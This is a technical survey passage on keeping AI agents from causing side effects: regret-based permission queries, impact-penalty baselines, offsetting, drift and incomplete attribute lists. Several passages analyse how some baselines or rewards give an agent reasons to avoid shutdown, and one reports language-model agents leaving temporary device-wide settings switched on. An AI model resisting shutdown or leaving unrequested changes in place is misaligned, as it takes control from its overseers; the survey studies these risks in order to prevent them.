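where $q'$ is any other question of the same size. This is the most the agent could lose by having asked $q$ instead of a better question. A minimax-regret question is one for which this maximum is as small as possible.

| Question about | Worst case for this question | Minutes | Minutes after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
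| carpet, door 2 | box 1 and door 2 free, carpet locked | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| carpet, box 1 | box 1 and door 2 free, carpet locked | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| carpet, box 2 | box 1 and door 2 free, carpet locked | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| door 2, box 1 | only the carpet free | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| door 2, box 2 | only the carpet free | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| box 1, box 2 | only the carpet free | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. If it could ask about only one feature, it should choose the carpet. In the worst case, only door 2 would have helped, and the robot takes 20 minutes instead of 8, a regret of 12 minutes.

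Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also avoids checking every question. For each question it considers, it finds the route that causes the most regret and adds the features that route changes to a pool. It then considers only questions drawn from the pool, and stops when no new features are added. It can also use the result for one question to rule out others. For the question about the two boxes, the route that causes the most regret is the one across the carpet, so any other question that leaves out the carpet has a regret of at least 18.

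Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier worked out minimax regret for planning problems with uncertain rewards. They compare it with maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, and find maximin too conservative. Maximin would not help the robot choose a question, because the worst outcome is always that the user forbids everything and the robot takes 20 minutes. A Bayesian agent would choose by expected value, but it needs to know how likely each answer is. Minimax regret needs no probabilities and guarantees a limit on the loss.

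That limit on regret is measured in the same units as the reward, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, although the best plan stays the same. This doesn't matter for the robot, which counts everything in minutes, but it would matter for an agent comparing several possible reward functions on different scales. The same work shows that an agent often cannot keep its worst-case regret low if it has to make an irreversible choice before the human can tell it what they want, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot asks before it moves.

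### Tests with carpets

In the experiments, a robot crossed a 6-by-6 grid to a switch in the opposite corner, moving north, east or northeast. Ten carpets lay in random places outside the left column and top row, so there was always a safe route. The robot did not know which carpets it could walk on. It preferred carpets because stepping on them carried no penalty, while a step elsewhere carried a random penalty between 0 and 1. Before moving, the robot asked one question about $k$ carpets. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials.

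They scored each question on a scale from 0, for the best possible question, to 1, for a useless one. Their algorithm always scored 0, as did a brute-force search through all sets of $k$ relevant carpets. Random questions did considerably worse. The brute-force search slowed down so quickly that they report its running time only up to $k = 3$.

The next best method was a greedy one that starts from the most damaging route, adds its features to the question, and repeats. It is faster, and nearly as good when $k$ is small, but it falls behind as $k$ grows. The difference was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When $k$ was close to ten, every method found good questions because there were few carpets to leave out.

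In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the greedy method has a worst-case regret of 10 where 1 was possible. These figures would result if, for example, the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and has no penalty, avoiding carpet 2 adds a penalty of 1, a separate route over carpet 3 has a penalty of 10, and a route without carpets has a penalty of 20. The greedy method asks about carpets 1 and 2. If carpet 1 turns out to be locked, the robot takes the route without carpets, although carpet 3 might have been free. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 risks only the extra penalty of 1 for avoiding carpet 2.

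Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which each carpet is free with probability $p$ and the aim is low expected regret. Their method beat the greedy one except when $p$ was close to 0 or 1.

These are small problems with one kind of feature, and the method assumes that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. For larger problems, the agent would have to approximate. Approximating can make its questions less useful but not its behaviour less safe, because safety depends only on the plan it carries out, and that plan never changes a feature without permission.

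### When the agent knows no safe plan

Without the long way round, every route to the switch changes either the carpet or door 2. The robot could stay where it is, which is safe but doesn't get it to the switch. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, therefore require a safe plan to reach the goal as well. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds such a plan or proves that none exists, trying to use as few questions as possible on average.

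The human's answers are always correct, final and independent of one another. For each unknown feature, the agent also starts with a probability that the human will call it free, which the 2018 method did not need. In the worst case, the agent asks about every unknown feature and then knows for certain which ones are free.

To choose its next question, the agent keeps two lists. The first gives the set of features that each possible route would change. In this version of the example, the sets are {carpet}, {box 1, door 2} and {box 2, door 2}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no safe plan exists. The second list gives the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked, which here are {carpet, door 2} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. If every set on this second list contains a free feature, a safe plan exists.

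Every answer shortens one of the lists. If the human calls a feature free, the agent crosses off the blocking sets that contain it, and if they call it locked, the agent crosses off the routes that contain it. The simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two rules gives each feature the score

$$p_{\text{free}} \times \frac{\text{blocking sets containing it}}{\text{blocking sets left}} \;+\; p_{\text{locked}} \times \frac{\text{routes containing it}}{\text{routes left}}$$

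and asks about the one with the highest score.

Suppose two routes both go through a door, and one crosses carpet A while the other crosses carpet B. The human will allow the door with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6. The door scores $0.5 \times 1/2 + 0.5 \times 2/2 = 0.75$ and each carpet scores 0.5, so the agent asks about the door first. If the human refuses, neither route is safe and the agent stops after one question. On average it needs 1.7 questions, which is the minimum. An agent that picks the route most likely to be safe, and asks first about that route's most promising feature, starts with a carpet and needs 2.24 questions on average.

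The simple rule does less well when a safe plan is unlikely. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each carpet, it still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the carpets first takes 2.09, because two refusals rule out a safe plan. The other rule finds this order by estimating how many questions would remain after each possible answer, taking into account how likely it is that a safe plan exists.

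Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on 6-by-6 grids with 5 walls and 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Both came close to the minimum number of questions, and the rule that estimates the remaining questions came closer. Both were also much faster than calculating the true optimum, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Simpler rules were competitive in some conditions. For example, a rule that only tries to prove that a safe plan exists did well when most carpets were likely to be free. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, calculating the optimum was infeasible, so the methods were compared with an oracle that knew all the answers in advance. The agent had 5 seconds to build its lists and worked with whatever it had found. The methods ranked similarly to how they had on the smaller grids.

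Zhang and colleagues give no guarantee on how far either rule can be from the optimum. If the agent had only one list to finish, always asking the question with the largest expected progress is known to be nearly optimal, but the agent doesn't know in advance which of the two lists it will finish.

### Regret compared with sensitivity

The regret rule and Proposition 5's rule of naming the most and least sensitive attributes both determine which held attributes to release next, but they divide the work differently.

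| | Largest sensitivity gap | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | the human | the agent |
| What the human must know | how the attributes rank at the current state, and how the two chosen ones trade off | whether they mind a change in each feature |
| What the agent must know | which attributes to hold | how all its actions change every feature |
| Promise | repeated rounds approach the best state, if utility is concave and the agent keeps making enough progress | no other question of the same size could have been better by more than a known amount |

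The regret rule requires much less from the human, which is an advantage given the doubts about whether anyone could know the sensitivities. It can also find changes that help only in combination. Permission to move box 1 is useless unless the robot may also open door 2, so a rule that considers one small change at a time would never suggest moving the box. An agent that compares whole routes can see that the two permissions are useful together.

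However, the regret rule treats permission as all or nothing. That suits a vase or a carpet, but the recommender's designer cares how much diversity there is. Suppose the proxy is $s_A + s_B$ at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ and the agent asks whether it may change diversity. If the designer says yes, the agent reduces diversity to 0 and utility rises from 16 to 17.10. If the designer also allows changes to well-being, the agent reduces that to 0 too, and utility drops to 14.14. Each permission puts a feature back in the situation of Theorem 1, where an optimising agent reduces it to its minimum.

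The regret also measures only how much the agent could gain on its own objective. Permission to change diversity raises the best value of the proxy from 2 to 10.1, however much the designer values diversity. The agent therefore asks about features that limit the proxy when held fixed, which the designer may or may not want to give up.

One remedy is a limited permission. If the designer lets diversity and well-being fall to 5 and no further, the agent reaches $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, the best state. Zhang and colleagues mention limited permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but the agent then has to plan for every relevant combination of values. They tried permissions to open a door if the robot closes it again. The greedy method asked about door 2 twice, once about leaving it open and once about closing it afterwards. Their own method asked about door 2 and the carpet, because closing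 a door takes only one extra step.

Another remedy is for the system to ask yes-or-no questions, as Regan and Boutilier's agent does. It asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a certain amount, and each answer narrows the range of possible values. A recommender could similarly ask whether a unit of diversity is worth at least 4 units of ad revenue. If the designer knew only that the weight lay between 0 and 8, three such questions could narrow it to a range one unit wide. The designer would then have the upper limit on the weight needed to set a penalty for lowering diversity.

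### Newer methods for asking

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose both what to ask about and how to ask. The agent can ask a person for approvals, corrections or demonstrations, as in Saisubramanian and colleagues' earlier experiments, or ask which of two actions is safer. It groups similar states and asks more often in groups where its model has been wrong. It picks a format by weighing the effort, how likely the person is to answer, and how well that format has worked so far. It uses the answers to learn a penalty for side effects, with mild and severe levels.

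Anand and Saisubramanian's agent assumes that its actions have no side effects until feedback indicates otherwise, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. It never gets stuck for lack of permission, but while it is learning, a gap in its knowledge can lead it to break a vase, whereas holding attributes fixed would only have delayed it. In four simulated domains, it avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that this did not substantially affect the task, but their figures are mixed. The average cost of reaching the goal rose from 40 to 46 when the robot pushed a box, but from 36 to 63 when it had to get past vases. In the vase task, the cost for an agent with complete knowledge was only 54. All the feedback was simulated or came from existing recordings.

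Answering a question also takes the person time. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of features or minimise the number of questions, whereas *CATWAY* (2026) assigns an explicit cost to asking. A robot chooses between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing. In one of the prompts, carrying it out costs 0 if the instruction is clear and permitted and 20 if it is unsafe or forbidden. Asking costs 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and refusing costs 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Let $p$ be the probability that the instruction is unsafe or forbidden, and leave aside instructions that are ambiguous or infeasible. The expected costs are $20p$ for going ahead, $1 + p$ for asking and $4(1-p)$ for refusing. The robot should go ahead if $p$ is below about 5%, refuse if it is above 60%, and ask in between. A strict hold would require a question even at 1%. If carrying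 out an unsafe or forbidden instruction cost 200 instead of 20, the robot would go ahead only below 0.5%.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent can learn when to ask a human, and how the human can learn when to check the agent. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human simultaneously either trusts it or checks. The human can replace the action or switch the agent off only if the agent asks and the human checks. The main theorem covers games in which both players' incentives follow a single shared function and asking is a burden to the agent. In these games, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human is not made worse off.

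Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications that a designer should meet by setting the costs and penalties. The guarantee therefore depends on those settings, and the human cannot overrule an agent that never asks. In their small gridworld, an agent whose original route led through lava learned to ask near it and reached its goal without any violations. The human did not need to know the goal and only picked random moves that avoided the lava. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the model to cases where the agent also knows how good its own proposal is, which the human cannot observe.

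All of these agents need to know, or learn, which questions are relevant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what an agent can achieve when it begins with no knowledge of its environment and can make irreparable mistakes. The agent can ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation. It tries to maximise the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A 99.9% chance per step leaves a 37% chance after a thousand steps.

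Their general result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But an agent can bring both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking towards zero, by asking mainly in unfamiliar situations, if two conditions hold. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, and advice must carry over between similar situations. The second condition means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, taking it in another adds risk at most in proportion to the distance between them.

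Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Under similar assumptions, the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than time. But the improvement can be very slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the shortfall grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 for $n = 1$ and about 530,000 for $n = 10$, which is more than half the number of steps.

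## Which levels count as current

To hold an attribute at its current level, an agent needs a number for that level, and "current level" can mean several things. The original level is the attribute's value before the first round. The round-start level is its value at the latest revision of the proxy. The no-agent level is the value it would have now if the agent had done nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the original level in Proposition 2, where there is only one round, and the round-start level in Proposition 5. The difference matters from the second round on. In the recommender, the first round ends at $(5, 1, 7, 5)$, and the designer then names engagement quality and diversity. An agent that holds the other two attributes at their round-start levels reaches $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, worth 20. An agent that holds them at their original levels must return ad revenue to 1 and well-being to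 7, so the second round ends at $(1, 5, 5, 7)$. The third round undoes the second, and the system alternates between these two states, each worth 18, for as long as the rounds continue. Gains add up across rounds only if the reference level moves, but then losses can add up too.

### How small drifts add up

Suppose diversity is a held attribute and the agent lets it fall by 1% in every round, which a designer could easily mistake for noise. If each round uses the level at its start as the new reference, diversity falls to $0.99^n$ of its original level after $n$ rounds.

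| Rounds | Diversity if the reference resets each round | Diversity if the reference stays at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 2.56 (37%) | 6.93 (99%) |
| 228 | 0.71 (10%) | 6.93 |

With a fixed reference, the agent has to restore the first 1% before it can lose another. If the reference is reset each round, the bound on harm from one round's drift does not limit the accumulated loss, because diversity falls by at most 0.07 in each round but by 4.44 over a hundred rounds. If the errors went up as often as down, they would mostly cancel, and diversity after 100 rounds would typically be about 10% away from where it started. But an optimising agent's errors will lean downwards, because lowering a held attribute frees resources for the proxy.

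If an agent permanently deletes 1% of an archive, no choice of reference can restore it. With a tolerance of 1%, a fixed reference at least rules out further deletion, whereas a reference that resets every round allows another 1% each time.

### References that move only by approval

If the reference levels never changed, the system would alternate between two states again, so there should be a ledger with one reference level per attribute. Each level should change when, and only when, the human approves a new one for that attribute. Here is the ledger after a first round in which both held attributes fell by 1% and the agent spent the freed resource on the attributes the human mentioned.

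| Attribute | Old reference | Level reached | New reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue (mentioned) | 1 | 5.05 | 5.05, approved |
| Engagement quality (held) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Diversity (held) | 7 | 6.93 | 7 |
| Well-being (mentioned) | 7 | 5.05 | 5.05, approved |

The new references add up to 101 units of resource, but only 100 exist. Some of the gains the human approved came from the drift. If diversity stays held in the next round, the unit it lost has to come from the attributes that the next proxy mentions. The human may prefer to approve 6.93 for diversity instead. The ledger shows the trade either way.

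The human has to approve each attribute separately, because approving the state as a whole moves all four references to the levels reached, and drift adds up as before. The human should also settle the rule for references before the round begins. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing agents' actions much as an insurer would, compares each action with a safe default. The contract fixes this default in advance so that the operator cannot choose the most favorable comparison after seeing the price.

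### Interference and offsetting

The ledger so far assumes that only the agent changes the world. When users, competitors or the weather change it too, an agent that holds an attribute at a fixed number will counteract those changes. Researchers who study side effects call this interference. In an example from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent holding the state of a room fixed would have to stop the clock on the wall.

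The recommender had this problem when users' attention shrank from 100 units to 64 and utility fell from 20 to 15.29. Suppose that without the agent all four attributes would have fallen from 5 to 4. An agent that holds the two unmentioned attributes at this no-agent level uses 32 units on them and has 32 left for the mentioned pair. The round then ends at $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, with a utility of 16.

Offsetting is the opposite fault, in which the agent completes its task and then undoes the result to return to the reference. The recommender offset its first round when it cut ad revenue from 5 back to 1 in the second.

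Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to find which references cause these faults. Their agents, built at DeepMind, do not hold a list of attributes. At every step, they receive the task reward minus a penalty,

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The baseline has the same role as a reference level, and the paper compares three.

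| Baseline | The agent compares the present state with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | the state in which it began |
| Inaction | the state the world would now be in if it had done nothing since it began |
| Stepwise inaction | the state the world would now be in if it had skipped only its last action |

A small grid with a sushi restaurant is used to test for interference. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way adds no steps. An agent with the starting-state baseline can have a reason to take the dish, because the starting state can't be reached again once the customer has eaten it.

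In a second grid, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would break without the agent, so an agent with the inaction baseline keeps receiving a penalty for the intact vase. The agent can avoid this by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* introduced the stepwise baseline, under which the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. But if the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks only some steps later, and by then the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare inaction rollouts, which simulate what would follow from the current state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

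### Measuring the deviation

The paper's measures of deviation build on reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and $y$ is three steps away, reachability is 0.97. If the agent can never get to $y$, reachability is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter and only irreversible changes count.

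The simplest measure, unreachability, is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which reflects how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every possible state $z$ of the world and takes the average amount by which it has become harder to reach than from the baseline:

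$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \big[\,R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\,\big]_+ .$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible states, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as 0.

Suppose the only thing that can change in a room is which vases are broken, and let $\gamma_r = 1$. With every vase intact, the agent can reach every combination of broken and intact vases. Each vase it breaks halves the number of combinations it can still reach, so breaking $k$ vases gives a relative reachability penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.25, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty therefore grows with the damage, but an agent that has already broken some vases is penalized less for breaking more.

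Relative reachability treats negative differences as 0, so it counts only losses, like a floor on an attribute. Krakovna and colleagues also try a version that counts changes in both directions, which resembles holding an attribute at an exact level. Their third measure, attainable utility, compares how well the agent could do on a set of other reward functions.

### Which variant failed which test

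In a third grid, a box stood in the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. In a fourth grid, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

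| Test and failure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the dish | relative reachability and attainable utility fail | all pass | all pass |
| Vase: puts it back on the belt | all pass | five of eight variants fail, one is mixed | all pass |
| Box: pushes it into the corner | unreachability fails | unreachability fails | unreachability fails |
| Off switch: disables it | all pass | relative reachability and attainable utility fail if they count only losses | no result |

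Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state is lost whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and cannot affect the agent's choice. Two variants passed the vase test with the inaction baseline because they count only irreversible losses. The agent can put a vase back on a belt, so lifting it off incurs no penalty, which leaves nothing to offset. Every variant that counted changes in both directions failed that test, but with the inaction baseline these variants left the off switch alone.

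Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did best overall, along with undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. But the tests were generous, because Krakovna and colleagues chose each variant's $\beta$ from eight values using a score that measured what the designer actually wanted, including safety. A designer with an incomplete objective would not have that score.

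They also saw a problem with treating inaction as the default. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent with the stepwise baseline gets no penalty for spilling it.

### Later criticism

Two years later, much of the same team argued against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout includes the breakage, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the coming breakage, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Drift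 causes harm in much the same way when the reference resets each round, because a loss that has already happened becomes part of the new reference.

They recommend comparing with inaction since the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. In a new run of the sushi test, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the dish in every episode without the inaction baseline and in none with it. When the agent had to approximate the reward with a neural network, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

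This brings back the risk that the agent puts the rescued vase on the belt again. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish effects that are the point of the task, such as the intact vase, from effects that are only a means to it, such as the open door. The agent should undo only the second kind. To protect the vase, the designer could reward every state in which it is intact, instead of rewarding the act of lifting it.

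Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find it unsatisfactory to prevent offsetting by rewarding finished states. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue those states despite their side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the environment, so that the agent leaves alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and may restore everything else. They propose this only for tasks with a clear goal state and leave open how to handle other tasks.

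The time since a change also matters. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that undoing a recent change is often fine, but undoing an old one can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Current language-model agents, by contrast, often fail to undo temporary changes. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who asks for less motion on the screen while editing a video. Agents switched on a device-wide setting and did not schedule it to switch off, although the calendar showed when the session would end. Across ten models, agents made no plan to reverse the change in 64% of requests meant to be temporary.

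The no-agent level is also hard to determine when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should accept a broken vase in those cases and avoid breaking it in the others, so an average over both is the wrong reference. The agent needs to know what would have happened this time, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to find that out outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment, any action leads to a very different world from inaction. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows real damage.

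The choice of baseline remains unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. It chooses stepwise inaction because the starting state baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, and the inaction baseline penalises it repeatedly for the same action.

### A reference for objectives that change

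A scheme with regular revision has something the gridworld agents lacked, a human who looks at the state between rounds. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Krakovna, suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The agent then has no reason to undo what it has just achieved, but it still has to clean up after itself between rewards. In a scheme with rounds, the human's approval can take the place of the task reward, and it can apply to each attribute separately. The reference for attribute $k$ then changes after each round by

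$$\text{new reference}_k = \text{old reference}_k + \text{outside change}_k + \text{approved change}_k,$$

where the outside change is the one that would have happened without the agent. Drift appears in neither of the added terms, so it cannot build up unnoticed. The agent does not undo approved gains, because they are part of the reference, and it has no reason to resist what other people do. Within a round it should still close the doors it opens.

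The guarantee of Proposition 2 also survives in a new form. Let $n$ be the state the world would have reached by the end of the round without the agent. If the agent keeps the held attributes at their levels in $n$ and the proxy is $U$ with those levels filled in, the same substitution gives

$$U(s) - U(n) = \tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) - \tilde U(n_{\mathcal J}).$$

The human is now sure to be no worse off than they would have been without the agent, as long as the agent does at least as well on the proxy as the world would have done on its own. They may still be worse off than at the start, as when attention shrinks and utility falls from 20 to 16. The agent can always hold the unmentioned attributes at their levels in $n$, because the state $n$ is feasible by definition. If the human wants the agent to work against an outside change, they can mention the affected attribute in the next proxy.

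A video site could estimate the outside change by leaving a random 1% of users on the old ranking. Suppose diversity rises from 7 to 7.3 for them and from 7 to 7.1 for everyone else. The new reference is 7.3, so the agent has caused a downward drift of 0.2 even though diversity rose. The site should keep the same users in this group from the start. If it drew a new group each round, those users would still show slow effects of earlier rounds, which the site would mistake for outside change. The method fails for attributes such as community well-being if the two groups of users influence each other.

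If nobody can estimate the change from outside causes, the agent can hold the last approved level and the human can correct the reference at each review. Any interference then lasts at most one round. Where doing nothing is dangerous, as on the highway, the agent needs a designed default, such as staying in its lane.

The original state is still worth recording. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a baseline can limit an agent's behaviour or serve as a standard for its performance, and that work on side effects uses it to limit behaviour. In the recommender, the agent would hold attributes at the moving references, while the designer would compare total utility with the original 16 to judge whether the rounds had helped.

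The agent's on/off status should never be held at its current level. Alex Turner, who helped introduce the stepwise baseline, commented under Vika's post that he liked the idea of comparing with the current state but that it gives the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off counts as a large change. Shutdown, like a new proxy, therefore has to count in the ledger as a change the human has already approved.

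## When the list of attributes is incomplete

The results so far assumed that the agent knows which attributes to hold. When holding is paired with revision, the agent must be able to hold every attribute the human cares about. The human must also be able to compare the sensitivities of all of them, because any attribute may be the most or least sensitive in some round.

The human needs less information, because drawing pairs of attributes at random also works and the agent can permanently hold any attribute that nobody can weigh. The requirement on the agent is harder to relax. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an agent that can maintain any attribute in the "complete attribute set", so its list of attributes to hold must be complete even if its proxy includes only two.

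In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy is incomplete because the human cannot practically list everything they care about, yet the remedy needs an agent that holds all of those things at their current levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the agent would have to protect "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and that the assumptions behind each of the two remedies are complex to implement. An agent might still protect things that nobody named by leaving large parts of the world alone, so the remedy does not quite contradict the model.

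### One missing attribute

An unlisted attribute is one the human cares about but that is neither in the proxy nor on the list of attributes to hold at their current levels.

| Kind of attribute | What the designer must know about it | What an optimising agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | roughly what it is worth | trades it against the other mentioned attributes |
| Held | that it may matter | leaves it where it is |
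| Unlisted | nothing | takes resource from it until it reaches its floor |

Suppose the recommender is at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, the proxy mentions ad revenue and engagement quality, and the agent holds diversity at its current level, but the designer forgot to list well-being. With a complete list, this pair would gain nothing because no resource would be free, but here the agent can take resource from well-being.

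| Proxy, A + B | Utility with no hold, C and D drained equally | Utility with C held and D unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 8.25 | 19.74 | 19.37 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 10.10 | 20.00 | 17.10 |
| 14.14 | 14.14 | out of reach |

When ad revenue and engagement quality have both reached 5, the agent with the partial list has left well-being at 1, and utility is 18. An agent with no list that drew evenly on diversity and well-being would have left both at 5, for a utility of 20. So a partial hold can be worse than none at the same level of the proxy, because the whole loss falls on the one unprotected attribute. This comparison somewhat favors the agent with no list, which has no preference about where its resource comes from and might have drained well-being alone.

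At the limit, the order is reversed. The agent with the partial list ends at $(5.05, 5.05, 7, 0)$, worth 17.10, and the agent with no list ends at a state worth 14.14. Holding diversity fixed keeps 49 units of resource out of the first agent's reach, so it runs out of things to drain sooner.

In the partial case, utility is still above the starting 16, but only because of the weights. The proxy gained 8.10 and well-being lost 7, so the human would be worse off than at the start if a unit of well-being were worth more than 1.16 units of ad revenue. Proposition 2 no longer applies, since it needs every unmentioned attribute to stay where it was. The single-round bound on drift still applies, but while the designer can try to keep drift small in a held attribute, an unlisted attribute will fall to its floor if the agent optimises for long enough.

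Leaving one attribute off the list can also bring back the unlimited loss of Theorem 2. Fixing the held attributes leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, in which the proxy omits only the unlisted attributes. If the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ was compact in the original problem, its subset with the held attributes at their fixed levels is compact too. The theorem then applies to the smaller problem, so full optimisation takes utility below any given level if the floor of the unlisted attribute is low enough. In this sense, holding 97 of 98 unmentioned attributes gives no better worst case than holding none.

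Repeating the rounds does not correct for an omitted attribute. Suppose the designer follows the rule of Proposition 5 but has never thought of well-being. Among the three attributes they know, ad revenue is one of the two most sensitive and diversity is the least, so they name those two, and the agent holds engagement quality at 1. The agent reduces well-being to 0, and the round ends at $(7.04, 1, 7.04, 0)$. The proxy rises by 6.07, but utility falls from 16 to 15.07. Later rounds level out the three known attributes and approach $(5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0)$, where utility is 17.32. A single permanent proxy naming those three attributes would have led to the same state without any holding or revision.

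### Whether revision finds what is missing

The human looks at the state between rounds, so they might notice a change in an unlisted attribute. But if they check only the listed attributes, they will see ad revenue up, engagement quality up and diversity unchanged, and the round will look perfect.

Proposition 2 offers two checks that do not require knowing which attribute is missing. First, if the list is complete, utility and the proxy gain the same amount. A designer who can roughly judge the overall state, and finds that it improved by 1 while the proxy rose by 8, has reason to think that something worth about 7 has been lost. Second, with diversity and well-being both held, ad revenue and engagement quality had only 2 units of the resource to share, which is too little for a gain of 8. If the agent achieves that gain anyway, the extra resource came from an attribute that is not on the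 list. Neither check is easy, since the first needs a sense of total utility and the second needs a good estimate of the constraint $C$. Still, they suggest that a designer should look hardest at the rounds that went surprisingly well.

An agent that learns from corrections can misinterpret them when its objective lacks the relevant attribute. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot arm that updates its objective when a person pushes it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's objective has a term for the distance to the table but none for the distance to people. Her push also happens to change the arm's distance to the table, so the robot concludes that she wants it closer to the table and moves there. Her correction changes the weight of an attribute already in the objective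 but does not add the missing one.

Their remedy is to ask how efficient the push was. The robot calculates $u^*$, the least forceful push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. If the person pushed straight down towards the table, the two are nearly equal and $\hat\beta$ is large. If they pushed mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the distance to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is small and the robot should suspect that the person meant something else.

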